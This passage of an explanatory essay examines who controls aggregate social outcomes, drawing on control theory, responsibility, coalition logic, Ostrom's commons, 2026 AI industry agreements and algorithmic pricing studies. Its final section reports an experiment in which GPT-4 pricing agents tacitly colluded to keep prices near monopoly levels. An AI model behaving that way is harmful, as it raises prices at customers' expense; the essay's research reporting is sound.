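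They also worry that humanity will become less varied. Societies have been resilient partly because their many institutions fail at different times and for unrelated reasons. By late 2025, three companies supplied an estimated 88 per cent of the market for language models that businesses connect to their own software. If many organisations leave decisions to a few similar models, they will tend to make the same mistakes at the same time.

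Their example of a working loop on this scale is the ozone layer. Scientists found that chlorofluorocarbons, the gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, were thinning it. Governments agreed to ban the gases and enforced the bans, and the layer is gradually recovering. Nobody bought deodorant in order to thin the ozone layer, so this was an unintended aggregate outcome that people later brought under control. They didn't need a world government, but they did need instruments to measure the damage, a treaty to settle what each country would do, and national authorities to enforce it. Humanity can therefore have a control loop for a particular goal without having a general one.

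The definition is less reliable when goals are implicit. Chin and colleagues let an observer infer a group's goal from its behaviour. They say, for example, that mathematics has the goal of discovering mathematical truths, although nobody set that goal. But if the observer may infer the goal from the result, every group counts as achieving its goals. The ten firms all replaced their reviewers, so one could say that getting rid of reviewers was the industry's goal and that the industry was in control when it lost money. Avoiding this requires evidence of the goal that is independent of the outcome, such as a vote, a treaty, or what people do when things go off course.

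The bans on ozone-destroying gases pass this test because governments had written down their goal before they acted. "Betterment", which Chin and colleagues suggest as humanity's overall goal, is so broad that it would be hard to say when humanity had missed it. A further problem is how a group can come to have a goal of its own, rather than one that an observer attributes to it. Some critics also doubt that humanity ever had control.

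### Tracking and tracing

The debate about autonomous weapons produced another account of control, with a different purpose. Campaigners and governments wanted weapons to remain under "meaningful human control" so that a human would still be responsible for what they did, but nobody had worked out what the phrase required. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, agree with Pettit that influence is not enough for control. A soldier who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on contributes to every attack but has neither the information nor the options to do anything else.

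Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control over autonomous systems, adapted from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the humans involved and to the relevant facts about its environment. The tracing condition requires that the system's actions be traceable to at least one human in the chain of design and operation.

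"Tracking" is a term from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose you see Roger Federer about to beat Rafael Nadal in a Wimbledon final, go to make coffee, and come back to see him serve for the match. You switch off, sure that he has won. But rain had stopped play, and the BBC was showing the previous year's final, in which Federer also beat Nadal. Play resumes later and Federer does win. Your belief is true and you had good reason for it, but you did not know, because you would have believed the same thing if he had lost. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare this with an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting snow in the background, so it gave the right answers only until someone showed it a husky in the snow.

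The parallel question for control is whether the system would have behaved differently if the people's reasons had been different. This is very close to the test for direction, so Pettit's distinction and the tracking condition support each other, although they come from separate debates. A system can track the reasons of its designers or of legislators as well as those of the person operating it. The reasons can also be bad ones, since Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow that a system under meaningful human control can pursue bad goals.

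Tracing deals with people who lack control at the decisive moment. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash, but she is responsible for it because she chose to drink knowing that she would drive. Similarly, an airline pilot has a duty to check in advance, or have others check, whether the cockpit systems will let him do what he ought to do in an emergency. If the engineers failed to do their part of that work, they may be the ones responsible.

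Both conditions presuppose something that people have built or put to use. Nobody designed most markets, but one can still ask how far a market would satisfy the conditions. Markets track some reasons well. If more people want bicycles, the price goes up and makers build more. But markets track people's reasons in proportion to what those people can spend, as the labourers who could not afford an early bicycle found. Reasons about the aggregate outcome itself may have no effect.

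The ten firms can serve as a test of this. Replacing its reviewers still saves a firm $3 million a year, but let the yearly cost to every firm vary, and call it *c* million. A firm that considers only its own accounts will replace its reviewers as long as *c* is below 3. If all ten do so, each ends up with

3 − 10*c*

which is a loss once *c* exceeds 0.3. As *c* rises from 0.3 towards 3, the case against replacement becomes almost ten times as strong, and the industry does exactly the same thing throughout. At 2.9, each firm loses $26 million a year. The industry does not track the managers' reason to avoid this loss, although every firm's staffing tracks its own manager's reasons very well.

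Tracing gives a less clear answer. The loss traces easily to humans, since ten managers signed the orders. But unlike the drunk driver, who could have prevented her crash by staying sober, none of the managers could have prevented the industry's loss. Perhaps one should look for whoever set the terms. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a philosophers' case in which a captain orders Jim to pick one prisoner to be shot and threatens to shoot them all if he refuses. Responsibility traces back to the captain, because he created the choice. A legislature that forbids firms to make agreements with each other also sets the terms, but it may never have heard of reviewers.

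The two conditions therefore extend fairly well to markets that somebody designs and supervises, such as a stock exchange or an auction of radio frequencies. For other markets, they can still show that control is missing, but they cannot serve Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's main purpose of giving designers a list of requirements, because those markets have no designer.

### A thermostat, an inflation target and a vowel

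Three cases show where the accounts agree and where they come apart.

| | Office thermostat | Inflation target | Change in a spoken language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has influence? | Anyone who opens a window | Everyone who sets a price or wage | Every speaker |
| Who has direction? | Whoever sets the dial | Government and central bank, in part | For most changes, nobody |
| Setting and resetting goals | Easy | Possible for the government | No shared goal for most changes |
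| Control loop | Works within minutes | Works with delays of up to two years | Exists only between people in conversation |
| Variety of response | Enough in ordinary weather | Too little for some shocks | Nobody to respond |
| Alignment of the parts | Simple | Partial, through incentives | No overall goal to align with |
| Tracking | Yes | Roughly | For being understood, but not for where the sounds go |
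| Tracing | To the occupant or installer | To ministers and committee members | To no one in particular |

Even in the easy case of a thermostat, the person at the dial is in control by Chin and colleagues' definition, and the device is not, because it sets no goals. If she wanted 18 degrees instead of 20, the room would cool to 18. If an installer put the thermostat directly above a radiator, it would track the radiator's temperature instead of the room's, much as the classifier tracked snow.

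In Britain the government sets the inflation target, currently 2 per cent, and a committee of the Bank of England sets an interest rate to meet it. The inflation rate is an aggregate outcome that summarises millions of prices, and no shopkeeper has it in mind when she changes a price. The Bank does not tell her what to charge, but when it raises the interest rate, borrowing becomes more expensive and saving more attractive, so people spend less and she finds it harder to raise her prices.

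British inflation reached 11.1 per cent in October 2022, after energy prices jumped. The Bank of England raised its rate from 0.1 per cent in late 2021 to 5.25 per cent by August 2023, and inflation was back at 2 per cent in May 2024, before rising above the target again. Energy prices had also fallen by then, so the rate rises were not the only cause of the fall in inflation. The Bank does have some control over inflation, but it is loose, because the Bank has few instruments and none of them can increase the supply of gas. It also cannot change its own target. Voters have even weaker influence, but it is not wayward in Pettit's sense, because if most of them came to want a different target, a party could offer it and win.

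Spoken language is at the other extreme. Between about 1400 and 1700, English speakers changed nearly all their long vowels. In Chaucer's time the vowel in "bite" sounded much like the one in today's "beet". Every speaker slightly influenced the people who heard them. A speaker who preferred the old vowels could keep using them, but she had no way to stop the language from changing.

People kept understanding each other as their vowels changed. When a listener looks puzzled, the speaker repeats the word or finds another, and so senses, decides and intervenes on a small scale. By Chin and colleagues' generous standard, one could say that speakers control whether they are understood, but that nobody controls where the vowels are going. The tracking condition leads to the same conclusion. This may be why language drift alarms so few people, since being understood matters most to them and still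 responds to what they want. The Skolts lacked that reassurance because the drift was in their herds and livelihoods.

A government can partly direct even a language. In the 1930s the Turkish state replaced many Arabic and Persian words with Turkish ones, and speakers still use many of the replacements today. A government can put new words into schoolbooks and newspapers and see whether people take them up, but changing how people pronounce a vowel would be much harder.

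### The view that nobody can control a social system

Steven Watson and Erik Brezovec would deny that even the Bank of England has control. In *Autopoietic Programs in an Autopoietic Ecology* (2025), which Chin and colleagues quote and answer, they call control a collapsing fantasy. They regard social systems as autopoietic, meaning that they continually reproduce themselves through their own operations. An outsider can perturb such a system but cannot instruct it, because its own workings determine how it responds. They think politics behaves more like a turbulent ecology than a machine. Instead of control, they recommend "attunement", which means learning how a system operates and intervening in ways that its own logic can sustain.

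*Irritation Design* (Mölders 2021) describes the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann's doubts about steering. Luhmann divided modern society into systems such as politics, the economy and science, with no centre above them. An event outside a system is at most an irritation to it until the system translates it into its own terms. Pollution, for example, leads politicians to make speeches, firms to raise prices and scientists to start research projects. Luhmann defined steering as an attempt to reduce a difference, such as that between the economy as it is and the economy a government would prefer. The government can prohibit something or make it expensive, and firms will then do whatever pays under the new conditions. They may produce more cleanly, but some may go bankrupt.

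Chin and colleagues reply that attunement is very close to what they mean by control. Somebody who observes how a system works and shapes its conditions is doing what the delivery company does with its schedules and bonuses. They see the disagreement as partly one of framing, since Watson and Brezovec emphasise the limits on what an outsider can achieve, while they themselves emphasise what an outsider can still do. They add that without a concept of control we could not distinguish situations that somebody can steer from those that nobody can.

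This last point seems to refute the claim that control never exists. The Bank of England can move inflation towards a number that the government has chosen, and could move it towards another, while a speaker can do nothing comparable with vowels. A strict reading of Watson and Brezovec leaves out this difference, since it allows only that the Bank perturbs prices and the speaker perturbs vowels. The economy responds by its own logic, but that doesn't rule out control, because sheep also respond to a dog by their own logic and the dog can still bring them to the gate.

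But the two views differ in more than framing, because they lead to different expectations. If Watson and Brezovec are right, a lever that has worked well may stop working as people adapt to it. This has happened in monetary policy. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once a government relies on it for control. From 1980 the British government tried to lower inflation by setting targets for growth in the money supply (mainly cash and bank deposits). The money supply repeatedly overshot its targets while inflation fell, so the two were not moving together as the policy had assumed. The government dropped the targets later in the decade and in 1992 adopted a target for inflation itself.

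Watson and Brezovec could describe this as an economy developing independently of the government's direction, while Chin and colleagues could describe it as a government abandoning a failed sub-goal but keeping the higher one. Both descriptions fit, and together they suggest that control over a social process depends less on finding a method that always works than on someone being able to notice when a method has failed and try another.

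Mölders, working in Luhmann's tradition, reaches a similar position and argues that steering is still possible under certain conditions. People cannot dictate how a bank or a ministry will translate a message, but they can make it hard to ignore, and some ways of doing this work better than others. He adds that the capacity to do this is unequally distributed and takes more than money or power.

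## When a group could have acted otherwise

In 1957 the British philosopher J. W. N. Watkins claimed that the people concerned could alter any social tendency if they wanted to and knew enough. If he was right, the Skolts and the ten firms had a power they failed to use.

Watkins was defending methodological individualism, the doctrine that a complete explanation of a social event rests on what individuals believe, want and do in their situations. For Watkins, an economist who explains inflation by full employment has given only a half-way explanation until somebody traces it to individuals. Miller (1978), in *Methodological Individualism and Social Explanation*, points out that the doctrine doesn't require anyone to be able to trace it. A physicist can say that the movements of molecules explain the effects of a bomb without following each molecule.

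The doctrine was mainly a way of excluding certain explanations. According to Ylikoski (2017), in *Methodological Individualism*, Watkins thought that either people alone move history or superhuman factors do too, and he wanted to rule out the second. He accepted that plans often fail and that people run into social obstacles, but he held that these obstacles, apart from physical ones, consist of other people, with their habits, loyalties and rivalries. This describes the ten firms well, because the obstacle for a manager who would like to save her industry's reviewers is the nine other managers rather than a law of history.

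Critics accepted that society consists of people but doubted that much follows from this. W. H. Dray's encyclopedia entry *Holism and Individualism in History and Social Science* reports Ernest Gellner's objection that people's dispositions are often the effect a historian needs to explain. In vicarious selection, for example, competition shapes what managers want, so the tendency helps produce the wants that are supposed to alter it. Steven Lukes, in *Methodological Individualism Reconsidered*, argued that explaining events by the actions of bank tellers and voters already assumes that banks and elections exist.

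The ten firms raise a simpler difficulty for Watkins, because the industry's loss occurs even though their managers want to avoid it and know how. He could answer that he said only that people *could* alter a tendency, not that they would. His claim then depends on what it means for a group to be able to do something.

### What everyone together can do

Logicians have a precise answer. In coalition logic, which Marc Pauly developed in the early 2000s, every person chooses an action, and all the choices together determine the outcome. A group is effective for a set of outcomes if it has a joint plan that secures one of them whatever everybody else does. In symbols, a group *C* is effective for the set *X* if

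there is a joint action *a* of *C* such that, for every joint action *b* of the people outside *C*, the outcome of *a* and *b* together is in *X*.

The order of the two phrases matters because the group must settle on its plan first, and the plan must then work whatever the others do. Wang (2026) stresses in *A Logic of Inability* that a group may be able to secure an outcome and still not do so. Collective ability in this sense is what a group can bring about if its members act together, which may be more than they can in fact organise.

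A group that cannot secure an outcome may still be able to prevent it. Wang (2026), in *Beyond Ability*, illustrates the weakest position with the game of matching pennies, in which two players each show one side of a coin. Neither player alone can guarantee that the coins match, or that they differ, but the two together can have whichever they like. The ten firms give a fuller example. Take the outcome "at least seven of the ten keep their reviewers":

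| Number of firms acting together | Can they secure it? | Can they prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | No | No |
| 4 to 6 | No | Yes |
| 7 to 10 | Yes | Yes |

If an outcome needs the cooperation of *k* people out of *n*, a group needs at least *k* members to secure it but only *n* − *k* + 1 to prevent it. When the outcome needs everybody, one person can prevent it. All states together can therefore secure a ban that every state must observe, but any one of them can prevent it.

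One axiom in *A minimal coalition logic* (2024) is that a larger coalition can achieve whatever a smaller one inside it can. The largest possible coalition is everybody, so the phrase "whatever everybody else does" doesn't apply to it. Everyone together can therefore bring about any result that some combination of human actions would produce. For example, everyone could return to Chaucer's vowels tomorrow, and every soldier in the world could go home by the weekend.

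So Watkins's claim is true, almost by definition, of any tendency that people could stop by some combination of actions, whatever those people want or know. Imagine ten strangers in front of a safe with a six-digit code that none of them knows. Some sequence of key presses would open it, so by the formal definition they are able to open it. Saying that humanity is able to redirect technological change may mean only that some combination of actions would redirect it. Wang's logic does not account for limited knowledge or resources, though Wang names both as natural extensions.

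### What the strangers and the firms lack

The strangers don't know the plan. Groups can lack such knowledge even when the facts are available, because people's interests affect what they believe. Miller gives the example of a man who has lost his job and asks his grocer for credit, saying that he will soon find work. He has overwhelming evidence that he won't, but he is sincere. He needs the credit and needs to think of himself as honest, and the belief satisfies both needs. In the same way, a manager may come to believe that her industry will always find senior staff somewhere.

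A group may know what to do and still need assurance, meaning good reason for each member to expect the others to do their part. Suppose customers would shun a firm if it alone had no reviewers, costing it $4 million a year. If the other nine firms keep their reviewers, a firm now does better to keep its own, since replacing them would leave it at −1.5 instead of 0. If the other nine replace theirs, it still does better to do the same. Ten managers who trusted each other could keep their reviewers indefinitely without any rules, but if each expected the others to replace theirs, all ten would do so and end up at −2.

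In the original example, assurance is not enough, because a manager who is certain that the other nine will keep their reviewers still gains $2.5 million a year by replacing hers. The firms also need enforcement, such as a contract under which any firm that replaces its reviewers pays an annual fine larger than that gain. Somebody has to be able to find out who has broken the contract and collect the fine.

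### Seven firms that hold back

The firms might not need all ten. Suppose that seven agree to keep their reviewers while three stay outside and replace theirs. Each of the seven bears three costs of 0.5 and ends up at −1.5, which is better than the −2 it would get if everybody replaced. The seven can secure this result whatever the other three do. (If any of the three also keeps its reviewers, the seven do even better.)

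| | Seven keep, three replace | One of the seven leaves | All ten replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm that keeps its reviewers | −1.5 | −2 | |
| Each firm that replaces them | 1.5 | 1 | −2 |

The agreement could collapse because each member gains by leaving. A firm that leaves goes from −1.5 to 1, a gain of 2.5, and the gain would be the same with any other number of members. The remaining six fall to −2, which is what they would get with no agreement. If another firm leaves, the last five fall to −2.5. Seven is the smallest number of firms that can gain by holding back while the rest do as they please.

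The firms also have to decide which of them will join. The three outsiders do better than the seven by 3, so every manager would like the agreement to exist without their own firm in it. If four managers stay out, only six firms are left, and holding back no longer benefits those six.

An agreement can be easier to keep if the choice is repeated. Suppose the firms could dismiss and rehire reviewers each year, and the other six would abandon the agreement the year after a member left. The firm that left would gain 2.5 in the first year and lose 0.5 each year after that, so it would break even by the end of the sixth year and be worse off from then on. If all ten firms had agreed, it would lose 2 each year after the first and be worse off by the third. A broader agreement is therefore harder to reach but easier to hold together. But the threat of collapse works only if the firms notice a departure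 quickly and their managers expect to be there in six years.

### Three directors and a contradiction

Before a group can agree on a plan it needs a goal, and its members can each have consistent views without the group having any. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, worked out why. Suppose that three directors run an association of the ten firms. They all accept that the association should propose an agreement if, and only if, replacing reviewers will cause a shortage of senior staff and the firms could enforce an agreement to keep them. They vote as follows:

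| | Will there be a shortage? | Could the firms enforce an agreement? | Should the association propose one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First director | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second director | Yes | No | No |
| Third director | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director's answers are consistent, but the majority's are not. The association has decided that both conditions for an agreement hold and that it should not propose one. This is called the discursive dilemma. The directors could avoid it by voting only on the first two questions and drawing the conclusion from the results, and the association would then propose an agreement. They could also avoid it by voting only on the last question, and the association would then not propose one. The three directors hold the same opinions in both cases, so the association's decision depends on which procedure they use.

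List and Pettit proved that no procedure, including majority voting, can guarantee complete and consistent results on connected questions if it accepts every consistent combination of opinions, gives every member equal weight, and treats all the questions in the same way. They later argued in *Group Agency* (2011) that a group can still form consistent goals, but only if it sometimes takes a position that most of its members reject. Companies and parliaments have rules for doing this, but humanity has none for most questions. So when Watkins supposes that "the individuals concerned" want to alter a tendency, there may be no fact about what they want as a group.

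In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) propose building such procedures into AI development. They use social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine conflicting preferences into one decision. They note that a small number of people now make most of the important choices in developing an AI system, and they want everyone the system affects, including the general public, to have a say at every stage. The first stage is deciding whether to build the system at all. Later stages include deciding which data to collect, who labels them and how, which architecture to use, and what the training should reward.

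Bachmann and colleagues match these decisions to problems that social choice theorists understand, such as choosing several winners at once or dividing a fixed total among competing uses. They also treat the finished system as a rule that turns people's preferences into outcomes, so researchers can check how its behaviour responds when those preferences change. Most people know little about model architectures, but they may care about a system's cost, bias or effect on the environment. Bachmann and colleagues suggest that advocacy groups or regulators could speak for them on the technical choices.

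The proposal would give people a way to set goals for a system, which is one of the requirements of control. Bachmann and colleagues offer a framework for comparing procedures, but they do not recommend or test any particular one. The discursive dilemma could also return, because the stages are connected. Majorities might vote for very little personal data, very high accuracy and a low price, a combination that no system may be able to offer. A vote inside one company also does not bind its rivals. If the public persuaded one developer to give up a profitable product, the others could still sell it, and that developer would be in the same position as a single firm that keeps its reviewers.

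### Villages that kept their pastures

Many groups have limited their own use of shared resources, though arguments like these might suggest that groups hardly ever do. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected cases in *Governing the Commons* (1990). In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule of 1517 forbade villagers to send more cows to the shared alpine pasture than they could feed through the winter. A local official fined those who broke the rule and kept half of each fine. The villagers were still managing the pasture in common more than four centuries later. In Alanya in Turkey, around a hundred fishers drew lots for fishing sites each September and moved one site along each day, so that everyone had a turn at the best places. A fisher who found somebody else at his site had a strong reason to object, so the fishers needed hardly any other monitoring.

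Ostrom identified eight conditions that the lasting arrangements had in common and that most of the failed ones lacked. The ten firms would meet some of them:

| Ostrom's condition | The ten firms |
|---|---|
| Clear limits to the resource and to who may use it | Partly, since new firms can enter |
| Rules that suit local conditions and share costs fairly | Possible, since all ten firms are alike |
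| Most users can take part in changing the rules | Possible |
| Monitors who are users or answer to them | Fairly easy, since staff move between firms and talk |
| Penalties that start small and rise | Only if the firms can sign a binding contract |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | Possible |
| Outside authorities accept the users' right to organise | Doubtful under competition law |
| Several layers of organisation for large systems | Necessary if foreign firms compete |

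Michael Cox and colleagues reviewed 91 later studies in 2010 and found that the evidence mostly supported these conditions. This is a reason to think that people can avoid ruining what they share without a government or private ownership. But Ostrom's main cases involved between 50 and 15,000 people, who generally lived near each other and expected their children to do the same. The benefits of holding back also went largely to the people who held back. Neither is true of firms in different countries that can sell the same software everywhere.

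### States that gave up a technology

Evidence about states bears more directly on technological drift. The geologist Peter Haff argues that the world's technology forms a "technosphere" with its own dynamics, which individual people cannot influence. Donges, Lucht and colleagues reply in *The technosphere in Earth system analysis* (2017) that governments and other large organisations can have "macro-agency", a collective capacity to direct technology that arises from many people's agency but differs from it. They accept that past investment makes change hard, since owners of coal mines and oil fields want to recover their money. They cite the ban on ozone-destroying gases and Germany's decision to give up nuclear power as successes.

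Germany could carry out its decision alone because it wanted to end nuclear power only within its own borders. It closed its last three reactors in April 2023, while France kept dozens running. The ozone treaty depended on many countries. It restricted trade in the gases with countries that had not joined, so a country that stayed outside would lose markets. The seven firms had no similar way to deal with outsiders.

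Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* (2022) argues that states have held back from technologies more often than people tend to assume. Some of the best-documented cases involve weapons. Sweden worked on an atomic bomb after the Second World War, gave up in the 1960s, and signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. In 1995 governments agreed to ban laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them on a large scale. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, and a treaty banning them followed in 1972. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme, which it could do because the treaty did not provide for inspections.

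A determinist can say that these states gave up little. Swedish leaders expected American help against a Soviet attack, and many officers considered germs unreliable as weapons. This objection is partly right, since states probably find it easier to give up what they need less. But if determinists discounted every such case, their view would be as impossible to refute as the claim that societies adopt what suits them.

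Maas makes a related complaint in his essay *No True Scotland*, about people who dismiss surprising cases from earlier societies by saying that those societies were not "true" technological civilisations. He finds that none of the usual tests for a true one draws a defensible line. Monumental building is a poor test, for example, because farmers living close to subsistence in Neolithic England built Silbury Hill, a mound comparable in age and volume to the pyramids of Giza. Another test counts only societies that led towards the industrial revolution, but historians disagree about what caused it. Maas therefore wants to admit the surprising cases as evidence and then weigh each one.

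This is a good rule for collecting evidence, but it doesn't establish how much a given case proves. The city of Cahokia in North America grew large and powerful without writing, which is evidence that societies can develop along different paths, but not that anybody in Cahokia considered writing and rejected it. Sweden's decision not to build a nuclear bomb is better evidence of direction, because the government had a valuable technology within reach and debated it for years before deciding against it. Together, the weapons cases make it hard to maintain that states can never hold back. They also suggest that holding back is easier when few states can build the weapon, inspectors could find it, and its advantage is doubtful.

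### A lawsuit and a declaration

Two disputes over AI in 2026 concerned the same requirements. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting slower AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the American government for a narrow exemption from competition law so that companies could talk about safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work need not wait for an exemption.

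Public statements are about the weakest assurance that rivals can give each other. If even these carry a legal risk, a binding contract with fines carries a much greater one, and the companies then lack the seventh of Ostrom's conditions, official acceptance of their right to organise. Antitrust law restricts such agreements for a good reason, however. The makers of fluorescent lamps and the electricity producers also cooperated, and they used their agreement to keep an efficient lamp from the public. Companies that can agree to slow their research can probably also agree to keep prices up. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, put the question to antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), and most of them opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

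Governments can make agreements that would be illegal for companies. On November 9, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026), they promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

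The shared alerts could help with knowledge and, to a small extent, with monitoring. The agreement lacks enforcement, since a company can hardly break a promise to test where appropriate. Signing required little, which may also explain why competing companies were willing to sign. The seven firms could gain without the other three because each outsider did only limited harm. With Google and the two leading AI countries outside the agreement, a signatory that accepted a costly limit would have little reason to expect the whole industry to slow down.

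By the formal definition, the companies and governments can restrain AI development, and some of them have taken a first step towards organising such restraint. But in late 2026 they had no common goal specific enough to enforce, and the companies did not know what they could legally promise each other.

### Responsibility without control

If a group has an ability that it cannot yet organise itself to use, its members may seem to have an excuse. The philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees examined such cases in *Responsibility Voids* (2011). A responsibility void exists when a group produces a bad outcome and no member is responsible for it. Braham and van Hees argued that voids can occur in committees for causal, normative or epistemic reasons.

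Their wider work contains a test that helps with the ten firms. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she causally contributed to it and had an opportunity to avoid contributing. An action contributes if it is a necessary part of some set of actions that was enough to produce the outcome. Seven replacements are enough to leave all ten firms with a loss. Any one manager's decision, together with those of six others, was therefore enough to produce the loss, and without hers the other six would not have been. She could also have kept her reviewers. So all ten managers pass the test, although none of them could have prevented the loss on her own.

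A void could still arise for the other two reasons. A manager may have had no way of learning that reviewers become senior staff. Or keeping them might have ruined her firm, and people cannot fairly demand that she accept ruin when the other nine will go ahead anyway. In the example, her payoff would fall from −2 to −4.5, and whether that is too much to ask is a moral question that can't be answered from the payoffs.

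The political philosopher Iris Marion Young thought looking for culprits was often the wrong approach. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), she describes Sandy, a single mother who must leave her flat because a developer is converting the building. Sandy spends her savings on a car so that she can live within reach of her job in a distant suburb. She finds a flat, but the landlord wants three months' rent in advance, which she no longer has. The people she deals with treat her decently and follow the ordinary rules. Young calls her situation a structural injustice because many people acting within accepted norms have together put some people at risk of losing their homes.

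Young holds that everyone who contributes to such a process shares a responsibility to help change it. This responsibility concerns the future and does not imply guilt, and people can meet it only by acting with others. It also varies with a person's power, privilege, interest and "collective ability". Young uses this last term more narrowly than the logicians do, to mean access to groups that are already organised, such as unions or churches. The signatories of the Paris Call have a good deal of collective ability in her sense, while a reviewer who has just lost her job may have very little.

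In her foreword to the book, Martha Nussbaum objected that Young lets people off too easily, because someone who had a responsibility to act and did nothing for years deserves blame for those years. This seems right, and it meets Braham and van Hees's requirement, since the person had an opportunity to act and did not take it. A manager who keeps her own reviewers and never raises the matter with the other nine has avoided contributing to the loss, but on Young's view she has not yet done her share.

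## Pricing, hiring and research: what AI-driven processes show

The ten firms and their reviewers are invented, but petrol stations, landlords, employers and scientists have handed decisions to software. Pricing, hiring and research have become AI-driven processes, in which AI systems make or shape many of the decisions. Those who adopt the software usually expect to gain from it, and researchers have studied what happens when many adopt it.

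### Two petrol stations in one postcode

Since 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change to a federal agency within a minute, so that drivers can find the cheapest station nearby. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) used these reports in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* to study pricing software that learns from past sales and rivals' prices. The software became widely available to German stations in 2017. Their data covered 16,027 stations from January 2016 to December 2018, and they measured each station's margin, which is its pre-tax price minus the wholesale price.

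No public record shows which stations installed the software, so the study infers adoption from abrupt shifts in how often a station changed its prices, by how much, and how quickly it reacted to a rival. It counts a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures shifted within four weeks. About 30 per cent of stations met this test, most of them in mid-2017.

Comparing adopters with other stations could mislead, because a capable manager might install the software and also raise margins in other ways. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. Head offices train and subsidise their stations, and their decisions should not depend on how well any one station is run.

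The most revealing comparison was between postcodes with exactly two stations:

| Stations using the software | Average margin |
|---|---|
| Neither | Basis of comparison |
| One | No change |
| Both | Up 3.2 cents a litre, about 38 per cent |

Adopters with no competitor in their postcode saw no significant change either. If the software had only helped owners predict demand or wholesale costs, these stations should have gained too, so the most likely explanation is that it weakened competition. In the version they published in 2024, Assad and colleagues found the same pattern in postcodes with three stations, where margins rose only if all three adopted. Two of the four researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), summarised the later results under the same title, putting the average effect of adoption at about 15 per cent and the effect where every station adopted at almost 40 per cent.

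An invented example shows how faster reactions can have this effect. Two stations each sell 5,000 litres a day at a margin of 10 cents a litre and make €500. If one cuts its price by 2 cents, it sells 7,500 litres a day and makes €600 until the other matches the cut. Each then sells 5,000 litres at a margin of 8 cents and makes €400. The cut may be worthwhile if the rival takes several days to react. If the rival reacts within minutes, the first station almost immediately makes less than before, so it has no reason to make the cut. Economists call it tacit collusion when firms keep prices high in this way without an agreement.

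The German data fit this explanation. Where both stations had adopted pricing programs, each became more likely to follow the other's price cuts immediately, but no more likely to follow its price rises. Margins began to climb only about a year after both had adopted, as one would expect if the programs needed time to learn. The government's reporting system, which gives every station its rivals' prices, may have helped the programs.

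There is no direct evidence that owners or vendors agreed on anything. Brands supported the software, owners paid for the equipment, and vendors wrote the programs. One vendor reported that 80 to 90 per cent of owners kept its default settings. But the higher margins were hardly an accident, since owners bought the software to earn more and one vendor promised in its promotional material that the software would avoid price wars. Competition authorities and legal scholars had warned of the danger by 2017.

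In a postcode with two stations, either owner could apparently have prevented the rise in margins by not adopting the pricing software, since margins did not change where only one station adopted it. Neither owner had a reason to refuse, because both stations' margins rose. Drivers had a reason to prevent the rise, but they have no say in what a station installs. The stations gained at their customers' expense, unlike the ten firms, which ended up with a loss that none of them wanted.

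Competition law offered drivers little help because, as Clark and Ershov explain, it mostly targets communication between competitors. A firm that adopts such software on its own breaks no law in most countries. Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities test pricing programs in simulated markets and flag any that punish a rival's price cuts. Authorities would first have to know which programs are in use, and accounts of the German market conflict. Harrington (2024) writes that many German stations adopted software from the Danish company a2i Systems, but a2i told Assad and colleagues that it had never been active in Germany.

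Germany did change its rules for petrol prices in 2026, but in response to an energy crisis caused by the Iran war. From 1 April, stations could raise their prices only once a day, at noon. *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins* (Jung, Schildknecht and colleagues, 2026) examined the first weeks. ZEW, one of the institutes involved, reports in its summary, *The 12 O'Clock Fuel Regulation*, that margins on petrol rose by around 6 cents a litre. This is early evidence from an unsettled market. If it is right, the government influenced margins but did not direct them, since it presumably did not want drivers to pay stations more.

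### Language models that avoid price wars

German stations adopted their software years before companies could buy agents based on large language models. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024; most recently updated August 2026) tested whether such agents would also keep prices high.

In each run of their main experiment, two competing firms set prices over 300 rounds, each using its own agent based on GPT-4. Each agent could see both firms' past prices and its own sales and profits, and it could leave notes for itself. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit. They did not mention collusion or retaliation, or reveal that the competitor was a computer. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

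Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. One repeated that profit was the goal. The other pointed out that a firm usually sells more if it charges less than its competitor. Prices ended up above the competitive level of 1.47 with both versions, but they were much higher with the version that stressed profit, which brought the firms close to monopoly profits. With the other version, the average price was about 1.69, compared with the 1.92 a monopolist would charge.

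The agents' notes suggested a reason, which Fish and colleagues tested in a way that would be impossible with human managers. They restarted a run from an earlier round, with the agent's plans replaced by a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then set a higher price than it had the first time, so at least part of the effect came from this kind of reasoning.

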